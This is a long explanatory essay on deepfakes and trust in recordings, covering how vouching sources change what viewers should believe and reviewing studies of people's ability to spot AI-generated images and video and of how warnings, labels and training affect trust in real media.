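Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, compares the problem of trusting video to one René Descartes raised in the 17th century. Descartes asked how he could trust his senses if a demon might be producing all his experiences, and he answered that God would not allow such a deception. Viewers cannot tell from a video alone whether it is accurate, but they can look for a trustworthy source to vouch for it, such as a news organisation with a good record.

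The bribery example shows how much a guarantor can help. Once fakes were common, there were 100 genuine videos and 180 fakes, so a viewer could be only about 36% sure that a video was genuine. Suppose a news outlet checks all 280 and shows only those it passes, which are 80% of the genuine videos and 5% of the fakes. It would show 80 genuine videos and 9 fakes, so a viewer who sees one of them should be about 90% sure that it is genuine.

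The same result follows from the ratio that measures how much a viewer can learn from a video. The video alone has a ratio of 5, and the outlet's approval multiplies it by 16:

5 × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 80

That is almost as good as the ratio of 100 that videos had when fakes were rare. The improvement depends entirely on how well the outlet tells real videos from fakes, as the table shows with other invented figures.

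| What the outlet passes | Genuine videos shown | Fakes shown | How sure the viewer should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| 80% of real videos, 50% of fakes | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 80% of real videos, 20% of fakes | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| 80% of real videos, 5% of fakes | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 40% of real videos, about 1% of fakes | 40 | 2 | 95% |

An outlet that passed 80% of both fakes and real videos would leave the viewer 36% sure, however famous it was. Even the outlet that passes 5% of fakes would leave a viewer only 45% sure of an event they had thought 1% likely.

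Journalists could not filter this well just by looking at the videos. Passing 80% of real clips and 5% of fakes takes a d′ of about 2.5, and the volunteers in the DF26 test scored about 0.8. An outlet would also need information from outside the image, such as who filmed the event and whether anyone else saw it. Harris accepts that deepfakes make outlets' work harder and that outlets may have to use other people's footage less often.

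Viewers also need to know how well the outlet catches fakes. Suppose a viewer thinks an outlet is equally likely to pass 5% of fakes or 80% of them. That viewer should be only 51% sure that an image it shows is real, even if the outlet passes just 5%. A viewer who assumes the outlet passes 5% of fakes when it passes half will be 90% sure when they should be 47% sure.

Harris recognises that people often misjudge sources. Trusted broadcasters quickly convinced much of the world that astronauts had landed on the Moon in 1969, but some people decided the broadcasters were showing a hoax. He regards misplaced trust as a problem older than deepfakes.

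A case from 1920 supports him on that point, though it is not reassuring. Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. He considered that they might have posed cardboard cut-outs, but decided that one girl's "frank nature" was guarantee enough. Sixty years later, the women admitted that they had used cut-outs. Conan Doyle had thought about the source, as Harris advises, and misjudged it. Any readers who trusted Conan Doyle would have been misled too.

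Hackers can also take over trusted channels. In July 2020, they promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. *Video on demand* concedes that perhaps no security measure can fully prevent this, but points out that hijacking a trusted account is much harder than generating a fake.

### Whether cheap fakes break the comparison with the past

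Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is out of date. Like Atencia-Linares and Artiga, he was writing when convincing deepfakes were hard to make, and he thought most were laughably bad. In one fake from 2022, the Ukrainian president's head sat off-centre on his neck. In December 2025, the Blog of the APA's *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* described wholly generated video as increasingly common, and the best clips in DF26 could pass as real.

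His main argument, however, does not depend on fakes being hard to make. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed in 2016 that people still trusted news photographs even though digital photographs were easy to manipulate. Lopes's explanation was that news photographers consider manipulation unprofessional and punish it.

Rini has a good reply to the point about digital photographs. People could check them against video. In 2019 a photograph circulated in which Joe Biden seemed to be nibbling his wife's finger on stage, and a journalist looked for a video to find out what had happened. So the fact that trust survived Photoshop doesn't show that it will survive fake video, because there is no more convincing kind of recording to check video against.

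This reply is weaker against the example of early newspapers. News photographers around 1900 earned the public's trust even though they had no reliable film to fall back on. Filmmakers were faking scenes from the Spanish-American War of 1898, some of them with toy boats. But newspaper readers then were learning to rely on something new, whereas viewers today would be losing something they have relied on since childhood.

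The number of fakes also matters. Suppose that convincing fakes came with half of the false accusations of bribery instead of a tenth. There would be 900 fakes, and the videos' ratio would fall to 1, so the videos alone would not be evidence either way. The outlet that passes 5% of fakes would now show 45 of them alongside its 80 genuine videos, so its viewers should be 64% sure. To bring that back to 90%, it would have to cut its error rate to 1% while checking 1,000 videos instead of 280. These figures support Harris, since the outlet still helps viewers when the videos alone are no evidence. They also show that as fakes become more common, an outlet has to catch a larger share of them to stay as trustworthy as it was.

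Videos can now be faked quickly, which removes another safeguard. In 2016, a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the cameras or the more than 100 reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. Rini notes that the videos were persuasive partly because nobody could have faked matching ones that fast. Today, journalists would also have to establish who had filmed each one. That takes time, and Rini points out that corrections rarely spread as far as the fakes.

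The most serious difference from the past is that many people who post videos have no career to lose. Habgood-Coote suggests that ordinary users could enforce norms themselves, citing a 2014 case in which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. This shows that users can organise against fakes, though shaming works best on accounts that want to seem authentic. He also proposes taking down freely available deepfake software, which would stop some new users but not remove copies already downloaded.

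Norms will therefore hold better in some places than in others. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argues against Rini and Fallis that deepfakes can seriously harm a liberal democracy with sophisticated mass media only under particular conditions. This implies that countries with weak news organisations, or with good ones that few people trust, have less protection from deepfakes.

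### Footage from unknown witnesses

Harris writes that even a realistic-looking video from an anonymous account provides only limited evidence unless a more reputable source backs it. This is sensible advice for avoiding fakes, but it puts genuine witnesses at a disadvantage. Abraham Zapruder was a bystander when he filmed the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963. People in the crowd disagreed about what they had seen and heard, and his film helped investigators decide between their accounts. A stranger who posted such a film today would need someone else to vouch for it.

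Rini raises the same problem in a footnote. In the 19th century, members of marginalised groups were especially likely to be unfairly disbelieved. Video has sometimes helped such groups confront a public that would not take their word, as when people used their phones to film police brutality against Black Americans. Those videos were valuable because viewers did not need to trust the person holding the phone. If viewers come to trust the source rather than the image, people without a reputation lose the most.

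Habgood-Coote also thinks that marginalised groups suffer the worst harms when knowledge-gathering goes wrong, and he criticises proposals that support established news organisations without addressing their faults. On his account, though, an unknown witness would still have trouble being believed, because viewers cannot easily tell whether a stranger has followed the norms.

The outlet in the bribery example rejects 20 genuine videos along with 171 fakes. A viewer who learns that it rejected a video should therefore be only about 10% sure that the bribe happened, the same as with no video. An unchecked video would leave viewers 36% sure, so an honest witness whose video the outlet rejects is worse off than if the outlet had never checked it.

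These mistakes could fall more heavily on strangers. Suppose 80 of the genuine videos come from people the outlet already knows and 20 come from strangers. If the outlet passed 90% of the videos from its contacts and only 40% of those from strangers, its overall rate would still be 80%. Viewers could know exactly how accurate the outlet was overall without knowing that it rejected most of the genuine videos from strangers.

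Outlets can reduce this problem by checking strangers' footage more thoroughly. A witness who is afraid of the police can give an outlet their name and the original file without having either published. The public then has to take the outlet's word that it checked, so a video that contradicts an official's lie can convince only people who trust the outlet.

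## How well people tell real images from generated ones

Viewers would depend less on an outlet's approval if they could recognise fakes themselves. Researchers usually test this by showing people a mix of real and generated images and asking which are which. Average scores in recent tests range from 43% to 85%, and the choice of images seems to explain much of the difference.

Generated images have become harder to recognise. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Das describes 54% as close to chance, although that depends on how often people also mistook real photographs for generated ones.

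### Portraits made with ChatGPT

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, first showed 110 people 96 portraits of strangers, half of them real photographs and half faces invented by ChatGPT. Participants correctly identified 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the generated faces, so they judged generated faces to be real more often than they did real photographs. Discernment (d′) was −0.5. A value below zero suggests that people noticed some difference between the two kinds of picture but mistook which kind was real.

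By contrast, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) found that people were right 85.2% of the time on average. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people judged 20 portraits each. The real photographs came from the same public collection that Kramer and colleagues used, and ChatGPT made some of the fakes.

The gap is probably due to how carefully Kramer and colleagues prepared their fakes. They asked ChatGPT to copy the background and lighting of a particular photograph. Then they adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur by hand, because ChatGPT's pictures were consistently high quality while the real ones varied. If people in the other study were using that high quality to spot fakes, their skill would not help much against someone who spends a few minutes in a photo editor.

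Most other results fall between these two. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz were right in 62% of about 287,000 answers. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult cases, and 165 users scored 54% and improved little when they tried again. The intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* scored 72% before their training.

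An often-cited study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated images, found that people call real faces fake about as often as they call fake faces real. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* reports that 315 people judged 128 faces each, half of them real, and were right 48.2% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing.

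Kramer and colleagues reused 96 of the real photographs from that study, which allows a rare comparison over time. Their participants accepted 58% of these photographs as real, up from 51% in the earlier study. They tended to doubt the same ones as the earlier participants (correlation 0.66), so some genuine photographs apparently look fake. There is no sign that people had become more suspicious of real faces between the two studies, although the fakes shown alongside them had changed, and that can affect which photographs people accept.

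It is unclear whether people know how well they can tell real images from generated ones. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, the more confident participants were more accurate. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of faces in which the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

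### Shared and rephotographed images

Pictures online have often passed through several apps, and each one may compress them and remove detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested how this affects people's ability to tell real images from generated ones. They left some images untouched and sent others through services such as WhatsApp and Instagram two to six times. They "re-digitised" a third set by printing the images or showing them on a screen, then scanning or photographing them.

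The 192 participants judged the images in quiet conditions on a high-resolution display, with no time limit. One group saw everyday scenes and was right 69% of the time. The other saw "special scenarios", such as wars, disasters, political events and medical emergencies, and was right 60% of the time. Both groups recognised about 80% of the real photographs, but the everyday group caught 58% of the generated images and the other group only 40%.

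This suggests that people are worst at spotting fakes on the subjects where being fooled matters most, but the difference may also come partly from the generators used. Li and colleagues made the war and disaster images with two fairly recent generators, whereas some of the everyday fakes came from much older ones and were probably easier to catch as a result.

The overall scores combine two rounds, one before participants saw a few extra examples and one after. In the first round, the groups scored 65% and 55%. The war and disaster group did especially badly in that round with images that had been through the apps, accepting 79% of the real ones and 77% of the generated ones as real. With re-digitised images, they did slightly worse than guessing, accepting 65% of the real ones and 71% of the generated ones.

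People noticed that the task had become harder. They were at least somewhat certain of 52% of their answers about untouched images, 38% of those about images sent through apps and 23% of those about re-digitised images.

### Video

People also struggled with recently generated video in the DF26 test and the one by Xue and colleagues. How hard a fake is to catch depends partly on how it was made. Viewers in a test by Sarfraz and colleagues caught 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still picture, 49% of clips in which a model had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 43% of clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description alone, which takes the least effort of the three methods.

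People do better with some other kinds of fake. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged a mix of real and fake clips, with most of the fakes altered only in part, and were right 75.3% of the time, though they often missed subtle changes to part of the picture. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people caught 70.7% of deepfake clips, and 98.9% of the clips they called fake were fake. The DF26 volunteers also did better with older deepfakes, catching about 70% of those in a second collection, according to Shykula and colleagues. Experience with older deepfakes could therefore leave people overconfident about judging newly generated video.

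Most of these tests used silent clips, and hearing a voice might help people spot a fake. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), people did better than chance with both faces and voices, but they did not show a general ability to detect fakes across the two.

Software is not yet a dependable substitute for human judgment. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a January 2026 study in which AI systems did far better than people on images, but people may still have been better on video. The best of the 17 detection programs that Li and colleagues tested was right about 90% of the time. Another program, SAFE, caught 98% of the untouched generated images but fewer than 1% of those that had been through the apps. People judging everyday scenes in the first round caught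 65% of the untouched generated images and 47% of those that had been through the apps.

### What people answer when they are undecided

At the end of their test, Li and colleagues asked participants which answer they preferred when unsure. Of those shown everyday images, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those shown images of wars and disasters. Li and colleagues call this a crisis of trust and worry that people will doubt genuine news pictures.

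The participants' actual answers leaned the other way, as they did in several other tests. The last column of the table shows how often people would answer "real" if half the items were real. The final row, from *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), is an older result for comparison.

| Test | Real items recognised | Generated items caught | "Real" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT portraits (Kramer and colleagues) | 62% | 20% | 71% |
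| Wars, disasters and similar (Li and colleagues) | 79% | 40% | 70% |
| Everyday scenes (Li and colleagues) | 80% | 58% | 61% |
| Clips of people speaking (Shykula and colleagues) | 76% | 53% | 62% |
| Clips of varied scenes (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 57% | 54% |
| Images from 2023 (*Seeing is not always believing*) | 67% | 56% | 56% |

People answered "real" more than half the time in every row. Xue and colleagues found no bias toward either answer. The viewers in these tests therefore didn't reject everything they saw, although they did reject between a fifth and two-fifths of the real items.

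Participants could sincerely prefer to answer "AI-generated" when undecided and still accept most fakes, because a convincing fake doesn't leave them undecided. But this can't explain their answers about re-digitised images. They were unsure of more than three-quarters of those answers, yet said "AI-generated" for only about a third of the images. If they had really treated doubtful images as generated, they would have said it most of the time.

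The question also came after a long test about fakes, when "AI-generated" may have seemed the more careful answer. People's answers about their default are therefore better evidence of how they think they should judge images than of how they do.

### Doubts about an unaltered video

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that come closer to ordinary viewing. Each participant watched one version of an educational video about viruses, presented by an unknown actor. The researchers asked only afterwards whether the video had been digitally altered, and participants could answer "I don't know".

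The first experiment, with 333 people, tested whether poor picture quality makes a video less credible. Participants who saw a version with a ghostly second image on top rated its message 5.8 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 6.2 for the unaltered version. The second experiment, with 355 people, tried a fainter ghost image, a slight echo and a one-second delay between picture and sound. None of these made the video clearly less credible than the original.

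In the third experiment, 365 people saw either the original video or a version with a deepfake face, a deepfake voice or both. Only the version with both clearly reduced credibility, from 6.2 to 5.6. Viewers learned as much about viruses from the deepfakes as from the original.

Of those who saw the deepfake with both face and voice replaced, 54% said it was altered. Only 14% of those who saw the original said the same, but 39% did not know, so fewer than half thought it was unaltered. A quiz with only two answers would have hidden this uncertainty. If half of the undecided viewers had guessed "altered", about a third of those who saw the original would have wrongly called it altered.

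People who suspected an alteration tended to find the video less credible, especially in the third experiment (a correlation of −0.40). Suspicion may have reduced credibility, or people who disliked the message may have been quicker to suspect the video. Still, the full deepfake scored 5.6 out of 7, which means that many viewers believed what the presenter said about measles while thinking that someone had altered the video.

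Wegmann and colleagues ran the experiments in 2023 with a fairly crude method that pasted a small animated portrait onto the presenter. Viewers would probably catch fewer of today's fakes. Some of the doubt about the original may also come from the wording of the question about digital alteration, since someone could reasonably answer yes for a video with ordinary editing.

### Why headlines are easier to judge

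The evidence on news is more encouraging. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, pooled results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had debunked. As noted earlier, it found that people reject true information more often than they accept false information.

Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually consider a large difference. Pfänder and Altay also compared how far people's ratings of true and false news were from the correct answers. For example, suppose people rate false news 0.36 and true news 0.60 on average, on a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate). They are off by 0.36 on false news and 0.40 on true news, so they doubt true news slightly more than they believe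 false news. Across all the studies, this lean towards doubt was 0.32 standard deviations, a small effect.

The lean towards doubt depended heavily on how researchers asked the question. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and close to zero in studies with a seven-point scale. People were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other political side, and showed no clear lean towards doubt about headlines that favoured their own.

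There are good reasons not to apply these results to images. False news is often recognizable because it tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news. Readers can also compare a headline with what they already know. But a generated picture of a crowd in the rain may show nothing surprising. DF26 generated clips from descriptions of real ones, or from a real clip's first frame, so what the clips depicted gave viewers little help in telling which were real.

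The two kinds of study also differ in what participants judge, which is whether a claim is true in the headline studies and how an image was made in the image studies. An old photograph of one war with a caption about another is a real image used in a false report. Someone good at recognising implausible claims might reject that report and still be unable to recognise a generated image.

Pfänder and Altay found that people doubted headlines with pictures more than headlines alone, and were no better at telling true from false when a picture was present. People may already distrust news pictures, or they may have been reacting to Facebook, since the comparison was between separate studies and many of them presented the news as Facebook posts.

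### What detection quizzes cannot show

Usually about half the items in these quizzes are fake, so the results are hard to apply to everyday viewing. If half of all clips are fake and viewers are as accurate as the DF26 volunteers, 69% of the clips they call fake would be fake. If only 5% are fake, then out of 1,000 clips they would correctly call about 26 fake and wrongly call 228 fake, so about nine in ten of the clips they call fake would be real.

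People might be less suspicious if they thought fakes were rare, which would be sensible when most images are real. A quiz therefore can't show how many real recordings people reject in an ordinary feed. The right proportion of fakes for a quiz is also uncertain. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026), Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If he is right, the usual mix in quizzes is realistic for popular posts, but it surely contains too many fakes to represent the photographs that friends send each other.

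People taking a quiz also know to look for fakes, so they may be more suspicious than they would be while scrolling. Pavão's users spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image, and Sarfraz's viewers could replay clips without limit. Quiz scores may therefore overstate how often people notice fakes in daily life, even if they accurately measure what people can do when they try. *As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) used a test designed to resemble ordinary online viewing, and its 1,276 participants did little better than chance with images, audio and video.

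People may not automatically register that a face is generated. Mitrevska and colleagues measured electrical signals from the brains of 30 people as they looked at real faces and at generated faces that a separate online group had consistently recognised as AI. The three signals they studied were the same for both kinds of face, although people's eyes rested on the generated faces more briefly at a time. The sample was small and other signals might differ, but the result fits the idea that people often need to ask themselves whether an image is real before they can tell.

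Quizzes remove information that could help people spot fakes. Shykula and colleagues removed the sound from their clips and excluded any clip that contained text, such as a caption, a news ticker or a channel's logo. This is a fair test of whether people can spot a fake by looking, but viewers online can often also see who posted a clip, read other people's comments and search for other footage of the same event, any of which could expose a fake that looks perfect.

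It is less clear that people use information about a source well. Pfänder and Altay found that people were no better at telling true news from false in studies that displayed the source than in studies that did not. Most participants were judging headlines quickly in an online survey, with little reason to look anything up, so the result is better evidence about the effect of seeing a source's name than about the effect of checking the source.

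## What seeing fakes, or being warned of them, does to trust in real images

Researchers have tested how watching dozens of generated clips, discovering that one was fake after being fooled by it, or reading a warning about deepfakes affects people's trust in what they see next, including real recordings. Most of these experiences increase doubt, at least for a while, but seeing the same image twice makes people more likely to believe it.

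### After watching generated videos

Feeds of short videos show AI-generated and real clips in quick succession. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects viewers by splitting 100 people into two groups. One group first watched videos that the researchers clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while the other first watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people.

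The group that watched generated videos first had more doubts about whether the later ones were authentic, and felt less sure of their judgements. They also felt less connected to other people. These viewers knew the first videos were generated, which suggests that platforms may not preserve trust by labelling such videos.

The later videos were all made by people, so the extra doubt was mistaken. But someone who has just watched several generated clips has some reason to think the next one is generated too, and in a real feed that guess might be right. The experiment can't show whether the doubters would also have caught more fakes, because the second half had none. It is also better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. With 100 people in two groups, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more.

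### Finding out that a video was fake

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied what happens when people learn that a deepfake has deceived them. They presented 951 people in Germany with a real or fake item, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Before and after telling participants whether the item was real, they measured how credible participants found audio-visual media in general and how well participants thought they could tell real media from fake.

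People who learned that an item they had seen was fake then rated media in general as less credible, regardless of the item's format, while people who had seen a real item did not. Because the drop followed the reveal, learning about the fake seems to have caused it. Fact-checkers who expose a fake therefore correct one false belief but can make people warier of genuine recordings.

The experiment also affected people's confidence in their own judgement, even among those who had seen a real item. No deepfake had fooled this group, so perhaps realising that one could have fooled them was enough to affect their confidence.

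An earlier experiment suggested that fakes might reduce trust even when nobody reveals that they are fake. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, describe a spiral in which fakes make people uncertain, then distrustful, then cynical, and cynicism makes them careless about what they share. Their evidence came from 2,005 people in Britain who watched a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw a short clip with no explanation, while others saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice.

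Only 15% to 17% of those who saw each version thought Obama had really used the insult. The main difference was that more people said they didn't know after seeing a short clip (35% to 37%) than after seeing the full video (27.5%).

People who didn't know also reported less trust in news on social media, even after allowing for how much they had trusted it beforehand. But the short clips reduced trust through this extra uncertainty by only 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and had no clear effect on trust in any other way. The predicted spiral therefore starts from a very small drop in trust. Every group in the experiment also saw a deepfake, so it compared an unexplained fake with an explained one.

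The headline of their *Washington Post* article claims much more than the experiment showed, because the experiment measured trust in news on social media, not in all news media. In *New article*, Chadwick (2020) advised readers to ignore the headline, writing that the newspaper's editors had changed it without asking.

### When people see an image again

Seeing an image more than once, by contrast, makes it more credible. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people a series of photographs and AI-generated images, and later asked them to judge some of the same images along with new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether they were photographs or AI-generated.

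Psychologists already knew that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before. *Seeing Is Believing?*, a Tel Aviv University study, was by its own account the first to show the same effect with images. Repetition makes both real and generated images more believable, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. It favours whatever circulates most, so a fake that thousands of accounts repost has an advantage over a real photograph that appears once.

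Tel Aviv University also reports that repetition had a stronger effect on sceptical participants, who generally rated images as less credible. The university suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. A simpler explanation is that sceptics gave new images low ratings, which left more room for the ratings to rise.

These results are compatible with those of Wolf and colleagues. Someone could become more suspicious of videos in general after watching many generated ones, and still come to accept a particular fake after seeing it several times.

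### Warnings about deepfakes

Many people learn about deepfakes from warnings in the news. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such a warning in two experiments in 2020. Some participants saw a video directly below a notice stating that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that these could convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

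In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a video of an actor playing a politician, who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake with the same content. They then rated how much they agreed that the video was fake, on a scale from −3 to +3.

The warning raised this score by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between those increases could easily be due to chance, and it isn't evidence that the warning helped people tell the videos apart. Participants who saw no warning couldn't tell them apart either.

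The second experiment used a real video from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican. Among those who saw no warning, 24% thought the video was fake, compared with 35% of those who were warned. Warned participants were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so the warning left some of them with a false belief about his record.

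The warning raised doubt about the real videos by 0.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second, which are by convention medium and small effects. Most people who saw the warning above the Romney video still did not call it fake.

The warning may have had a stronger effect than a news story would because it appeared above the video. Nothing in it identified the video as fake, but viewers might reasonably have taken its placement as a hint. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people doubt a video when someone hints that it may be fake, but weaker evidence that hearing about deepfakes makes people distrust videos they come across days later.

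In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) separated the warning from the items that people judged. They assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how to use AI tools to create political disinformation, with a fake news report of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes as the example. Another watched a video about using the same tools to make art, and the third watched nothing.

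Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether the event had ever happened. Four were genuine, and four were false and made with AI. People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call an item false, whether or not it was. Their odds of answering "false" were 1.16 times those of the group that watched nothing, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

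The disinformation video did not improve discernment. The average d′ was 0.12 among people who watched nothing and 0.14 among those who watched the video, so both groups were close to guessing. This isn't surprising, because the video explained what AI could do but not how to recognise its output.

The evidence for extra doubt is also fairly weak. The result was statistically significant when the researchers analysed about 7,200 separate answers. But that analysis apparently ignored that each person gave eight answers, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. When they instead calculated a response bias for each person, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

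Most people who watched the disinformation video wrote that they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe, yet they called only about one extra item false for every three people. Surveys of how worried people are could therefore exaggerate how much their judgements have changed.

### Fact-checks, news coverage and labels

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test on written claims. The 6,127 participants, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of true and false political claims on a four-point scale.

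In the United States, nearly all the posts reduced belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Most also reduced belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false claims, but most of the posts reduced belief in true ones. None of the posts had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger on average.

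Although Americans' belief in false claims fell more than their belief in true ones, only the fact-checks clearly made them more discerning, by widening the gap between their ratings of the two. In Poland, one kind of news coverage narrowed that gap.

The researchers also wrote gentler versions of the posts to try to avoid this side effect. One said that misinformation was not widespread, but its readers still became more sceptical of true claims. Perhaps people remember the subject of a warning better than its reassurances. More than a third of participants failed a check on what their posts had said, which supports that explanation, although the results were similar among those who passed. The standard tips for spotting fake news, however, did not clearly increase doubt about true claims in either the United States or Poland.

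Labels that identify images as AI-generated are another kind of warning. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that these labels made people less likely to believe true claims accompanied by a labelled AI image, perhaps because they took the label as a sign that the claim was false. The labels also made people more likely to believe misleading posts with ordinary, unlabelled images.

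This second effect may occur because people assume that an image without a label has passed some kind of check. If so, labels can increase trust in unlabelled images. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, however, viewers trusted genuine videos less after watching videos disclosed as AI-generated. The difference could be due to how the items were presented. When labelled and unlabelled posts appear together, people may use the missing label as a clue, which is harder when one kind of video follows the other. In both cases, information about generated media led people to misjudge ordinary recordings.

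### Training people to recognise fakes

Most of these warnings told people to be careful but not what to look for. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short ways of teaching people to recognise generated images. They analysed answers from 1,112 of the 1,200 Americans they recruited.

One group read tips about common errors, such as extra fingers, unnaturally glossy skin and shadows that fall the wrong way. A second read the same tips next to generated images that illustrated them. A third played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on the error in each image. A fourth judged ten images, half of them real, and found out after each one whether they were right, but received no tips. A fifth read an explanation of how AI models generate images. A control group received no training.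 Everyone then judged five real and ten generated images.

The table shows the results, with d′ and c calculated from each group's average scores using the formulas from signal detection theory. The closer c is to zero, the less people leaned towards answering "real".

| Training | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | −0.35 |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | −0.23 |
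| Illustrated tips | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | −0.09 |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 1.30 | −0.24 |
| Feedback without tips | 60% | 84% | 1.26 | −0.38 |
| Explanation of how AI works | 64% | 84% | 1.37 | −0.31 |

Only the written tips and the illustrated tips clearly helped people catch more fakes, by 7.5 and 13 percentage points respectively. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did this without reducing trust in real images. That's plausible for the written tips but less certain for the illustrated ones.

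People who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80% of the real images, compared with 84% in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 9. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points as negligible, but they could not show that the change was that small for any of the five kinds of training. So the experiment did not find that training harmed trust in real images, but it did not rule this out.

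The formulas give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from extra doubt. If the illustrated tips had made people more suspicious but no more discerning, their d′ would have been the same as the control group's. With that d′, people who recognised 80% of real images would catch about 67% of fakes. The people who saw the tips caught 74%, so by this estimate about 7 of the 13 points came from better discernment and about 6 from a greater readiness to answer "fake".

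By the same calculation, about 6 of the 7.5 points gained with the written tips came from better discernment. Adding pictures may therefore have increased suspicion more than discernment. But if the lower score on real images was only chance, better discernment explains more of the improvement from the illustrated tips.

These results still compare well with those of the warnings. The training was also short enough to fit into a social media post. To explain why people might benefit from it, the researchers cite an earlier study in which only 2% of participants spontaneously examined images systematically, such as by zooming in, although this helped them notice manipulation.

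### How training can improve discernment without adding doubt

A tip improves discernment if it describes something much more common in fakes than in real images. Suppose 20% of generated images contain a malformed hand, and 1% of real photographs seem to. Someone who starts rejecting every image with such a hand catches up to 20 more fakes in every 100 and wrongly rejects only 1 real photograph in 100. Now suppose 40% of generated images look "too perfect", but so do 20% of real ones, because photographers retouch their work. Someone who starts rejecting every image that looks too perfect catches up to 40 more fakes in every 100, but also rejects 20 real photographs in 100.

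These figures are invented, but they show why a tip can go out of date. If only 2% of generated images still had malformed hands, the same person would catch 2 fakes for every real photograph they wrongly rejected, and would miss nearly all the fakes. Geissler and colleagues made some of their test images with DALL-E 3, now an old model. Newer generators make fewer of the errors the tips describe, so the same training would probably help less today.

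Other experiments support the use of specific tips. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* compared tips about generated images with general tips about false information. Both reduced belief in false headlines with AI images, but the specific tips did more to help people tell these from real headlines and led them to spend longer on each one. People who remembered more of the specific tips were also better at telling false headlines from real ones (correlation with d′ of 0.24), perhaps because the tips helped them, or because attentive people are better at both remembering and judging.

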